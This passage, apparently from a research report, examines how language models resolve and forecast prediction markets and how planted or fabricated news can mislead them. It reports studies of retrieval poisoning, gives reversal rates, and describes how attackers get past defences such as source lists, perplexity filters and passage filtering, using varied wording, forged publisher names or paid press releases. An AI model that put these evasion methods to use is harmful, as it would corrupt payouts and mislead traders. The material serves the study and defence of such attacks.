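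*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes a simulation in which one fake headline crashed the price in every run with 400 agents, because the agents all sold their whole positions at about the same time. Robinhood reported that AI agents were trading more than 150,000 accounts by September 2026, but these real accounts make up a small part of the market, hold different stocks, and are run by agents that read different news.

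Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tried to shift prices in 817 live prediction markets by placing trades rather than planting news. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to move if they had more traders, higher trading volume or an outside source of probability estimates. Outside estimates would offer less protection if they came from models that had read the same planted article as the traders.

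## Language models and the resolution of prediction markets

A wrong resolution sends all of a market's payouts to the side that should have lost, whereas a wrong forecast harms the people who act on it. As far as the published procedures show, neither Polymarket nor Kalshi lets a language model resolve a market alone. But models already advise on resolutions, and several teams have tested whether they could take on a larger role.

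### How Polymarket resolves a market

Polymarket relies on UMA, a network of people who hold a digital token of the same name. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal becomes the ruling.

After a first dispute, someone makes a new proposal and the two-hour period restarts. If someone disputes that proposal too, both sides present evidence on the chat platform Discord for a day or two, and UMA's token holders then vote for about 48 hours. They can choose Yes, No, "too early" or a 50–50 split, which pays 50 cents per share. The whole process takes four to six days.

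When Polymarket disputes go to a vote, votes count in proportion to the tokens a voter holds, and people who vote with the minority pay a penalty, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation. Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote.

When a dispute goes to a vote, the winner recovers their bond and receives half of the loser's. A challenger therefore risks $750 to gain $375, so someone with no bet on the market can expect to profit from disputing a proposal only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. People who have money on the outcome probably do much of the checking.

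UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) announced that only approved proposers could propose outcomes for Polymarket's markets, though Polymarket's help page still says that anyone can. By default, approved proposers must have made at least 20 proposals in three months with an accuracy above 95%. The first 37 included employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organization behind UMA, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Anyone can still dispute a proposal.

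Polymarket planned to move new markets to rebuilt software from 2 November 2026. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that the new system can take outcomes from UMA, the data company Chainlink or other sources. The security firm OpenZeppelin audited the contract that connects the system to UMA. This contract still uses proposals and disputes but lets administrators adjust bonds and waiting times.

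UMA's own language-model system, the Optimistic Truth Bot, only advises. It runs after a person has proposed an outcome, and posts its recommendation on X (UMA, 2025). For sports results and asset prices, it writes a short program that queries a data feed. For other questions, it searches the web through Perplexity. Another component, the overseer, checks the answer and can send it back.

### How Kalshi resolves a market

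Kalshi decides outcomes itself. According to its *Market Outcomes*, the wait for a decision is typically from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the resolution source publishes.

At Kalshi, two employees independently enter a market's outcome. Harrison, an internal agent built on Anthropic's Claude, then checks whether both entries match its own suggested answer, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*. Harder cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, get a further review that can include the chief regulatory officer. Harrison also checks draft contracts for ambiguous wording before trading starts, which may prevent more bad rulings than the final check does.

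This arrangement should catch typing mistakes and careless reading, but it offers less protection if the employees and Harrison all rely on the same misleading article.

Traders can ask Kalshi to settle a market, but the request is only a suggestion. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* adds that a committee of Kalshi's board can rule on ambiguous outcomes, and that Kalshi can settle a market at its last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to determine.

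Some contracts include safeguards against mistaken news reports. Under one set of election rules, Kalshi waits 48 hours after the named news organizations declare a winner before resolving the market, in case any of them retracts.

### How often models agree with the official outcome

Chainlink ran an early large test, described in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025). Its system, built on GPT-4o, rewrites the question with explicit dates, searches for sources, downloads the full pages and uses reasoning to determine the outcome. On 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trades, the system matched the official outcome 89.3% of the time overall, 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. If those three categories made up the whole test, about 30% of the questions were about sports, and all but one or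 two of the errors were on cryptocurrency or politics.

An accuracy of 89.3% means about 178 wrong rulings out of 1,660. The figure usually quoted for people, 98.2%, is the share of proposals that nobody disputed (UMA, 2025), so it would leave about 30 disputed proposals, not 30 errors. More than 80% of disputes are about whether a proposal came too early, so only about six of the 30 would concern the answer itself. However, a wrong proposal that nobody noticed would count as a success.

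UMA's figures from August 2025 allow a better comparison. Over three months, proposers who qualified for the approved list made 96% of all proposals and were right 99.7% of the time. Other proposers were right 85.8% of the time. The weighted average is 99.1%, or about 14 wrong proposals in 1,660. Other people could still challenge those proposals before they became rulings.

The true gap is probably smaller than 178 against 14. People can choose which markets to propose on and wait until the answer is clear, while GPT-4o had to answer every question. UMA also selected the approved proposers for their accuracy over the same three months. GPT-4o is now very old, so a current model with better search would probably make fewer mistakes.

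UMA's bot had processed more than 3,000 markets by June 2025, with about 78% accuracy. This rose to 95% when UMA left out "too early" and 50–50 cases, and to 99.3% on sports and asset prices. UMA attributes most of the gap between 78% and 95% to caution, since the bot answers "too early" when it can't find strong enough evidence. Such an answer delays a payout but doesn't send it to the wrong person. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) reports about 60% accuracy for an earlier prototype and argues that AI should propose outcomes while people keep the final decision.

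### Voting and debating models

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) had three models resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same evidence, up to ten sources returned by a single search. To reduce the chance that the answers were in the models' training data, it used only markets that closed after 1 May 2025, a precaution Vass and colleagues had not taken.

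The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and a small OpenAI model, listed as GPT-5 nano in the text but as GPT-4o in the results tables. Individually, they were right 81.2% to 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by each model's stated confidence was right 83.4% of the time. The vote produced only 12 more correct answers than the best single model, a difference that could be due to chance. Always answering No would have been right 59% of the time.

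Voting helped so little because the models failed on the same questions. If three models were each 82% accurate and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be about 91% accurate. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and answer again, which gave an accuracy of 76.1%. Kota concludes that confident but mistaken models led the others to abandon correct answers, but the study's figures don't support this. The models changed only 88 answers after reading each other's reasoning, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. That is a net loss of two, whereas the vote without debate was right on 87 more questions than the version with it.

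Most of the loss must have occurred before the debate began. When all three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the version without debate. Something else apparently differed between the two runs, so the experiment is poor evidence for or against letting models debate.

Disagreement among the models was a useful warning sign. The models were right on 98% of the 563 questions where they all agreed and were more confident than usual, but on only 58% of those where they disagreed. A market could let models settle the first group and send all other questions to people. The models would still get 12 of the 563 wrong. Kota also set the confidence threshold on the same questions used to measure the result.

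### Disputed markets

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket markets, which should be harder to resolve than undisputed ones. They ran each model three times and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's final ruling 89.6% of the time, Qwen Max 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 88.0%, GPT-4o 78.4%, and a version of GPT-4o designed for search 71.4%.

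The best scores are surprisingly close to the 89.3% that Vass and colleagues found on ordinary markets. One reason may be that most disputes concern timing. For example, a proposal made on Monday can be too early, but the answer is known by the time of the vote on Thursday. Another reason may be that some models found the ruling itself. Wen and colleagues instructed them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but such instructions are unreliable.

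Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict a dispute from a market's rules and dates alone. On a set with equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, the best model was right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They infer that disputes arise mostly from how events unfold, not from badly written rules. But the models may just be poor at spotting bad rules.

| Test | Questions | Share matching the official outcome |
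|---|---|---|
| Vass and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1,660 Polymarket outcomes with heavy trading | 89.3% |
| UMA, Optimistic Truth Bot | Over 3,000 Polymarket markets | 78%, or 95% without "too early" and 50–50 cases |
| Kota, three models voting | 1,189 Kalshi questions | 83.4% |
| Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | 89.6% |

All of these tests treat the official ruling as correct. If UMA's voters got a market wrong, a model was marked correct for repeating their error and incorrect for giving the right answer. This matters most for disputed markets, where the ruling is least certain.

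### Why models rule wrongly

The published examples fall into a few groups, though nobody has counted how common each one is.

Sometimes the sources lack the evidence needed to answer a question. One of Kota's questions was whether Glen Powell would host an episode of Saturday Night Live's 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and several listed other hosts. All three models answered No. A second search for his name would probably have corrected the mistake.

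Timing also causes errors. Another question was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of that year. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models' responses correctly stated that a forecast doesn't show what happened, but gave the answer No instead of indicating that the sources were insufficient. Vass and colleagues' system performed poorly on questions that require counting or ordering events, such as whether Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

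In both of Kota's examples, the models treated a lack of confirmation as evidence that nothing had happened. This is often a good guess, since most of the questions resolved No, but it won't protect a resolver from a planted report, which supplies the missing confirmation.

Models can also misread the rules. One market asked whether "Star" would appear on Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl*, and its rules made clear that the word had to appear in the lyrics. One model took "Star" to be a guest performer, while the other two understood the question but failed to find the word. All three wrongly answered No.

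A true report can still suggest the wrong ruling, often because its headline uses a looser word than the market's rules do.

### An invented example: a deal reached but not signed

Suppose traders in a prediction market are betting on whether two countries, Norland and Estmark, will sign a trade agreement by the end of 30 June. The market's rules require signatures from both governments and name their official websites as the resolution source. On 29 June a newspaper runs the headline "Norland and Estmark reach trade deal". According to the article's sixth paragraph, negotiators have settled the text and ministers will sign it on 3 July.

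The headline is accurate, and a resolver that reads only it would rule Yes. A resolver that reads the whole article but skims the rules might do the same, since most people would call this a deal.

On 29 June the correct answer is "too early", because the ministers could still bring the ceremony forward. On 1 July it is No, as long as the official websites show no signature before the deadline. By 4 July the mistake is even easier to make, because a search returns many genuine articles reporting that the two countries have signed, and the resolver has to notice that they signed three days late.

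The same kind of distinction has caused disputes in real markets. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports a dispute over whether an interim agreement satisfied a contract that required a "permanent" peace. In another market, traders disagreed about whether Israel's truce with the Lebanese government counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah. According to Mint, 87% of the UMA token vote was in favor of counting it.

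### When the source or the rules fail

A resolver can read everything correctly and still have no good answer. People made the Polymarket rulings described here, and there is no sign that a language model decided any of them, but a model would have faced the same problems.

The source a market uses to resolve can itself change. Some Polymarket bets on the war in Ukraine depended on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. In November 2025 the institute acknowledged an unauthorized edit to the map. The edited map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad, around the time a market on the town was due to resolve. The institute didn't say whether the edit was connected to betting. A model told to follow the named source would have accepted the edited map, however carefully it checked that source.

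Sources can also lag behind events. President Trump signed the bill ending a government shutdown on 12 November 2025, but the government website used to settle one market reportedly didn't show the reopening until the next day.

A larger dispute of this kind arose in 2026, over whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* reports that the company sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. Traders who had bet on Yes argued that the sale took place in time. Polymarket said in a notice that nothing had confirmed the sale before the deadline. The price of Yes fell below one cent while the vote was still under way.

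This would be a hard case for a model because the contract's short title didn't settle whether the rules were about the event itself or its confirmation by the deadline. A resolver should search for later reports if the rules are about the event, since those reports are the best evidence, but ignore them if the rules require confirmation by the deadline.

Some events have no source that everyone accepts. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of prediction-market design, gives Venezuela's 2024 presidential election as an example. The government declared that Nicolás Maduro had won, while international media and election observers concluded that Edmundo González had received more votes. Polymarket's contract paid out on González. A model instructed to give official sources priority would have ruled for Maduro, and one instructed to follow international reporting would have ruled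 for González, so whoever wrote the instructions would in effect have decided how the contract resolved.

The best-known dispute was over a Polymarket contract, with over $200 million in trades, on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers, which some news outlets called a suit and others didn't, so reading more articles would not have settled the question for a model. UMA's voters ruled No, and angry traders accused large token holders of controlling the result, which UMA's co-founder denied.

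Kalshi has taken its contracts very literally. One market asked whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call in January 2026. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the market as No. It is unclear whether Harrison checked that ruling.

### Who gains from a false report

Anyone who has bet on an outcome gains if the resolver wrongly rules that it happened. Suppose someone buys 20,000 Yes shares at 5 cents each, for $1,000. A mistaken Yes ruling would pay $20,000, so the bet makes money on average if a planted report has more than a 5% chance of producing that ruling, ignoring the cost of planting it. The buyer may not need the ruling, because if the report pushes the price to 15 cents for an hour, they can sell for three times what they paid.

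People do fabricate evidence about these markets. In October 2024 traders bet $44 million on whom an HBO documentary would name as Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin. Rahman and colleagues list 12 pieces of evidence that emerged over four days and judge four of them to be fake:

- a message from a long-dormant X account, claiming that its owner had been interviewed for the film
- a supposedly leaked email from an HBO executive
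- a professional-looking version of the film's closing credits
- a claim about a test screening

None of the fakes moved prices much, while most of the genuine evidence did. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one heavily traded market, and Rahman and colleagues classified the evidence after they knew the answer. Traders also had several days to assess the evidence and a lot of money at stake. A small market with a two-hour challenge period would attract much less scrutiny.

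Bettors can influence rulings in other ways. Rahman and colleagues cite research that found signs of traders manipulating the Bitcoin price just before short-term markets based on it settled. A resolver can reward this manipulation even if it reports the price accurately. UMA also found that some people encourage newcomers to make bad proposals, then dispute them to collect part of the bond.

Some UMA voters also bet on the markets they resolve. The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. Voting power is also concentrated, with the ten largest wallets casting more than half the votes in most disputes. In March 2025, a single holder used 25% of the voting power in a questionable ruling on a $7 million market, according to Crypto Valley Journal. Risk Labs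 says it has seen no credible evidence of manipulation, but *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to it.

One voter who bets on the disputes he helps decide defended the practice to the Journal, arguing that voters without a stake spend at most five minutes on research. The best argument for using a language model is that it has no stake and can read for longer than that. But people with bets can still publish the articles it reads, and manipulating one widely used model may cost less than buying a quarter of the votes.

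### How news, prices and rulings affect each other

Rahman and colleagues warn of feedback loops if AI systems write the news, trade on it and settle the markets. Parts of such a loop already exist. According to UMA, Polymarket has shown traders summaries from Perplexity and Grok on its market pages. A false report could therefore reach traders if a model retrieved it and included it in a summary.

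Prices can then influence the recommended ruling. UMA's overseer marks an answer as unsafe if the market price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite outcome. In the trade example, the headline might push the price of Yes to 90 cents. If the bot correctly answered No on 1 July, the overseer would reject the answer and prompt the bot to try again. After four failed attempts, the bot would report "too early", so the price check would cause a delay unless a retry produced a Yes.

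The check against the market price is useful when traders know something the bot has missed, such as a faulty data feed. It is much less useful when the traders and the bot have read the same false report, because the price then reflects the same error. The check also makes the bot's accuracy harder to interpret. By the time someone proposes an outcome, the price is often close to 0 or 100 cents, so the traders deserve some of the credit for the bot's correct answers.

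A false report could also change a payout without convincing any resolver. Kalshi has the power to settle a market at the last traded price, so a report that moves the price could affect the payout if the market turns out to be impossible to resolve. A false post from Kalshi's or Polymarket's own social media account might also look authoritative to a model, especially if the company ran a market on the event.

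### Whether planted reports would fool a resolver

There appears to be no published test of how models resolve markets when given false reports. The accuracy studies used real search results. In the planted-article experiments, one false article reversed most of the forecasts that opposed it, but the models were forecasting events rather than resolving markets.

Those reversal rates may overstate the risk for rulings. A forecaster reading about an invented fine can't check next week's share price, but a resolver can look for the fine on the regulator's website or in the source named in the market's rules. A resolver can also wait, while a forecast loses its value if it comes too late. On Polymarket, people who would lose money from a false ruling also have a strong reason to dispute it.

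Other features of resolution could make a planted report more effective. Whoever plants it can read the rules in advance and write an article that meets every condition. The ruling is usually all or nothing, so the model can't express doubt by moving from 20% to 50%. Many markets concern minor events with little coverage, and a quick ruling may come before anyone publishes a correction. An experiment could measure the effect directly, so I won't guess which of these arguments is stronger.

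Kota's design would suit such a test because it saves the evidence and gives every model the same copy. Researchers could add one false report to the evidence for each question and, in a separate run, a genuine article as a placebo. Repeating both runs with the official source included would show how much cross-checking protects a resolver. The questions should include minor events as well as major ones.

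## Defences and what they cost

Giving the model the full article helps against a slanted headline, and ranking newer documents first helps against outdated ones. Neither helps much against a planted report, because its body matches its headline and its date is recent, so ranking by date might even put it at the top.

Lu and Zhang added defences to their forecaster and repeated their attacks, and Zhang and Stadie did the same with theirs. A defence also changes forecasts when nobody is attacking, because it removes or rearranges genuine news. To measure this effect, Zhang and Stadie counted how many of the forecaster's decisions (up, down or too small to act on) changed when they switched on the defence. Some of these changes are noise, since re-running the forecaster without the defence also changed 18% of decisions based on a single forecast and 9% of those based on the median of eight.

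### Lists of trusted sources

Lu and Zhang kept only articles from a list of the 2,000 most frequent publishers, out of roughly 10,600 in their archive. When planted articles carried the names of obscure websites, five per question reversed 74% of opposing forecasts without the list and 14% with it, about the same as a re-run. The list barely changed the Brier score on clean news. But in an archive collected from the web, each page supplies its own publisher name, and when the same articles carried names from the list, they reversed 77%.

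A developer could check the web address an article came from, which is harder to forge, but that wouldn't stop someone who publishes through an approved channel. Zhang and Stadie point out that news searches cover paid press-release services, and cite a fake 2021 release about a partnership between Walmart and the digital currency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose by about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

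The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) objects that source lists judge a page's credibility by its publisher. This fails when an attacker edits a page on somebody else's site. The survey adds that excluding user-written pages loses many genuine first-hand accounts. Lu and Zhang found no average loss from their list, but a list of frequent publishers would probably do the most harm on obscure questions, where a local paper or a company's own website may be the best source.

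### Filters that judge the text

Machine-written text tends to be predictable, so a filter can look for articles with low perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each next word. A perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely words. Lu and Zhang found a median perplexity of 2.9 for their planted articles and 8.9 for genuine news. A filter set to discard 5% of genuine articles caught every planted one, or 92% of them when a different model calculated perplexity. But when the planted articles had more varied wording, the filter caught only 31% of them, and the rest still reversed 67% of opposing forecasts.

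Lu and Zhang generated their articles with a small model. Zhang and Stadie used larger models, and a detector of machine-written text scored 226 of their 230 drafts for prediction-market questions within the range of genuine news. Style is also a poor guide to truth, because reporters can use a model to write about real events and people can write false stories without one.

In passage filtering, a model judges whether each retrieved passage is fabricated, and the forecaster reads only those that pass. Commercial products such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields already screen retrieved text for hidden instructions, and Zhang and Stadie applied the same idea to false news. Their forecasting model judged five passages per question, one at a time. Filtering cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, close to the 20% they had measured when the search didn't find the planted article.

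The filter removed 99.7% of the planted articles, but also 34% of genuine passages. It removed 47% of the fresh genuine articles that Zhang and Stadie added as a comparison, because a model can't check events that happened after its training. In 5% of cases it left no text, so the model forecast from the question alone.

When no misleading headlines were planted, filtering changed 27% of decisions, 9 percentage points more than a re-run did. Forecasts also tended to become smaller. Of the clean forecasts that were large enough to act on before filtering, only 37% stayed that large and in the same direction.

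The filter was much worse at catching genuine articles with one altered fact. It removed 35% of them, and these articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without it. But an altered fact is less persuasive than an invented event, so filtering still more than halved the effect of the most damaging article tested.

Wang and Saxena argue that invented reports can read just like real breaking news, so a filter that uses only the text can't catch more of them without also removing more true reports. They recommend comparing defences at the same false-alarm rate.

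Other filters compare the retrieved passages with each other. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, tested one called GLAD, which is based on the assumption that genuine passages about a claim resemble each other in meaning and vocabulary. It scores 20 passages by how much each differs from the rest and discards the ten that differ most. GLAD removed 70–86% of the false passages, with almost no loss of performance on clean evidence. An older filter, with a reported detection rate of 94% on cruder fakes, caught only 27–38% of these fluent ones.

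GLAD's figures are less impressive than they look. It always discards half the passages, so discarding at random would catch about 50% of the false ones. Qazi and colleagues also added the false passages only to their fact-checking model's training evidence, not to its test evidence. And in news forecasting, the passage that differs from the rest may be the first report of a real event.

A developer could instead warn the model and leave the passages in place. This discards no news, but it seems to protect the model less. *Beyond Belief* (2026) finds that models in simulated tasks can act on false notices they say they distrust, and that a warning beforehand protects them only partly. Lu and Zhang's cautious forecaster had instructions to treat single-source reports sceptically, but five planted articles supporting Yes, which made the story seem to have more than one source, reversed 77%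 of its No forecasts.

### Separate forecasts from separate evidence

Another approach limits how many answers each planted article can influence, since some will get through. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called RobustRAG for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved text. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers so that a few bad ones can't decide the result.

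Because the answers were text, Xiang and colleagues combined them by counting keywords or by merging the model's predictions for each next word. Their method, RobustRAG, answered 71% of one set of questions correctly with clean passages, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, they could also prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a small number of planted passages contained.

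Forecasts are numbers, so a forecaster can take the median of several runs. Suppose seven runs read separate evidence and return 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.30. The median is 0.18. Now suppose planted articles push some of the runs to 0.95, starting with the lowest.

| Runs that read a planted article | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
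| 3 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

If planted articles reach fewer than half of the seven runs, the median always stays within the range of the unaffected forecasts. Once they reach four runs, the median jumps to 0.95 and is worse than the mean.

Lu and Zhang made one forecast from each article that passed the relevance filter, plus one without any article, and took the median. With this defence, one planted article for Yes reversed 18% of opposing forecasts instead of 56%. Five planted articles reversed 52%, because each question had only about seven forecasts and most of them often came from planted articles.

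Unlike most defences, this one improved the Brier score on clean news, from 0.250 to 0.222. The model read at most one article per run, which avoided the upward drift that comes with reading more. It still did better with no news, so the gain partly reflects how badly it used news without the defence.

Zhang and Stadie split the archive into eight parts, ran a separate search and forecast on each, and took the median forecast. A planted article sits in only one part, so it can reach only one run. The reversal rate was 14% with the article in one run's input and 82% with it in all eight. That comparison overstates the benefit of the defence, because an ordinary search often misses the article. When the forecasters had to find the article themselves, on the ForecastBench companies, the rate was 14% with partitioning and 22% with a single search of the undivided archive.

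With the partitioning in place, four planted articles that covered the invented event from different angles reversed 38% of opposing forecasts, about the same share as without it.

With nothing planted, partitioning changed 21% of decisions, compared with 9% for a re-run. It also reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third. If only one of the eight runs has read a true new report, the other seven outvote that run, just as they would if the report were false.

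*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) adapted this approach to web search. The model writes a separate answer from each page, and a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers agree, and settles ties in favour of higher-ranked pages. The mathematical guarantee assumes that planted pages make up at most a fifth of the results and that their answers usually contradict those from genuine pages.

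This method could discard real news. If four older pages name Berg as finance minister and one new page reports Berg's resignation, the four outdated pages form the largest consistent set. A high rank may also be a poor sign of reliability in forecasting, since the highest-ranked planted article in Lu and Zhang's searches ranked between third and fourth on average.

### Filtering and partitioning together

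The filter and the median have different weaknesses. Varied copies of an invented story can reach many parts of an archive, but the filter recognizes nearly all of them. An altered genuine article often passes the filter, but one such article can't move the median. Zhang and Stadie therefore ran the filter inside each of the eight parts. The table gives the reversal rates when the forecasters searched for themselves. The reversal rate was 9% in a re-run with nothing planted.

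| Planted articles | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented, different angles | 38% | 11% |
| 1 genuine with an altered fact | 12% | 6% |
| 4 altered | 17% | 7% |
| 8 altered | 19% | 14% |
| 16 altered | 26% | 18% |

Sixteen altered articles weakened the combination but did not fully defeat it. The rise from 7% to 18% is probably real, but with only 42 questions, the gap between 18% and the 9% for a re-run could be chance. Zhang and Stadie did not test more than sixteen altered articles.

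When no passages were planted, the combined defences changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% for a re-run. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%, and the filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read. Each forecast took 48 model calls (40 to judge passages and eight to forecast), compared with one for a simple forecaster.

Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy on clean news when tested alone. This is weak evidence that they are harmless, because all of these tests used stock questions, on which the forecasters had little accuracy to lose. Discarding two fifths of the genuine news could reduce accuracy much more on questions where reading the news improves forecasts.

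Only a developer who controls the archive can split it, so this defence is not available for the AIA Forecaster or xAI's system, which search the open web. Such systems could still separate pages after retrieving them, as RobustRAG does. Separating pages is harder when agents choose each search based on the last one, because a planted article found early can influence all of an agent's later searches. The developer would have to keep the agents from sharing sources, a defence that Zhang and Stadie list but did not test.

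### Verified origins

A system could act only on claims that a known organization has signed or officially filed. Wang and Saxena suggest this for company news, where the system could accept, for example, a filing in EDGAR, the US financial regulator's database. They note that a signature shows where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. Official filings can also be false. Zhang and Stadie cite a 2015 case in which somebody filed a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, and Avon's shares rose by 20%.

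The rule would also exclude a lot of true news. A company doesn't sign a newspaper investigation that exposes it, and it may not announce its chief executive's arrest promptly. Requiring a verified origin should work better for market resolvers than for traders, because many markets already name an official source and a resolver can usually wait for it.

### Counting independent sources

When two newspapers print the same agency report, journalists who want two sources for a story count them as one. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 19% of 200,000 English-language news articles closely matched an article from another outlet, usually because the outlets shared agency copy or an owner.

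Some models treat such copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues tested phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on false claims about invented people. It accepted 21% of the claims when it saw one report of each, and 90% when it saw three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one story lowered this only to 82%. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, true or false, although it had accepted 64% of the false ones after a single report.

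Removing the copies worked better than describing them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into thousands of real articles, grouped the likely copies, and showed the model one report per group. The next table gives the share of false claims that phi4 accepted.

| How the false claim spread | All reports shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or lightly edited copies | 57% | 9% |
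| Copies reworded by a model | 67% | 14% |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two sources telling the same lie without copying | 62% | 61% |

The share of true claims that phi4 accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. For the smaller Llama 3.2 it fell by 10 points, because repetition had also made that model more likely to accept true claims. The 9% figure is partly circular, since the researchers had originally found those copies with the same text-matching software. The models also read only the claim and the outlet's name, not the full article.

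Text matching alone found none of the reworded copies. A simpler test found most of them. It treated a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates, figures and quotations were new, and it wrongly merged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognized only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had reworked the same source, because journalists usually add new details. Zhang and Stadie's planted articles from different angles might pass as independent for the same reason.

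Other proposals define independence by origin instead of wording. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) treats two records as independent only if they share no original source. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) counts the separate parties that control the sources, so extra passages from the same party don't raise the count. Either rule could treat the roughly 150 Pravda sites as one source if the developer knew they belonged together, but someone who sets up ten new websites for a false story will try to hide the connection.

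Counting each source once can also discard real evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for reports whose errors are normally distributed, with the same variance and a correlation of ρ between any two. In that case, k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Five exact copies have a correlation of 1 and are worth one report. Five reporters who attended the same press conference might have a correlation of 0.5, which makes their reports worth 5/3, or about 1.7. Counting them as one report would waste some of the evidence, though counting them as five would be a bigger mistake.

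A milder rule would discount only events that rest on a single report. Zhang and Stadie suggest adding such a rule to AIA's supervisor. It would need no extra model calls, because the supervisor already noted weak sourcing in 29% of runs with a planted article, but it would do nothing in the other 71%. They also didn't measure how often the supervisor notes weak sourcing for true events, which determines how much genuine news the rule would discount.

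Every scoop starts as a single report, so a trader who waits for a second one will often trade too late. Wang and Saxena think that checking a story against separate news feeds is more promising than their trading team with an aggregator, but they haven't tested it, and the checking would also take time.

### Anchoring on a market price

A forecaster can also limit how far any article moves it by starting from the market price. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested this without planted reports on 856 Kalshi markets about whether a company would say a particular word on its next earnings call. A week before each call, GPT-5.1 received the previous call's transcript, up to 100 news items and the market price, with instructions to treat the price as a starting point and revise it. The final forecast was

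0.7 × market price + 0.3 × model's forecast.

This mixture had a Brier score of 0.1392, compared with 0.1402 for the price alone and 0.1470 for the model's revised forecast. Without the price, the model scored 0.1991. Kim and colleagues give no margin of error, and the mixture's improvement of 0.001 over the price alone could easily be chance. The mixture was also slightly less well calibrated than the price. On these markets, anchoring made the model's forecasts much more accurate, but mostly by making them resemble the price.

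Anchoring would have helped in the Tether case. With the same weights and the market price of 9 cents, the planted articles would have raised the final forecast from 0.11 to 0.35, instead of to 0.95. A trader following the Kelly rule would then have bet about 28% of their money on the false story instead of 95%, which would still have been a large loss.

Anchoring a forecast to the market price protects it less when the price is near 50 cents, because a small push can then move the forecast across 50%. Anchoring also slows the response to true news and isn't possible for questions without a market.

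The main objection, as with UMA's check against the market price, is that the false report may already have moved the price. If traders had read the Tether articles and pushed the price to 60 cents, the anchored forecast would have been 0.71. Forecasters that trade on their own forecasts could create this problem, since each would take the others' trades as independent evidence. An average price from the week before the report would be harder to distort but would leave out a week of real news.
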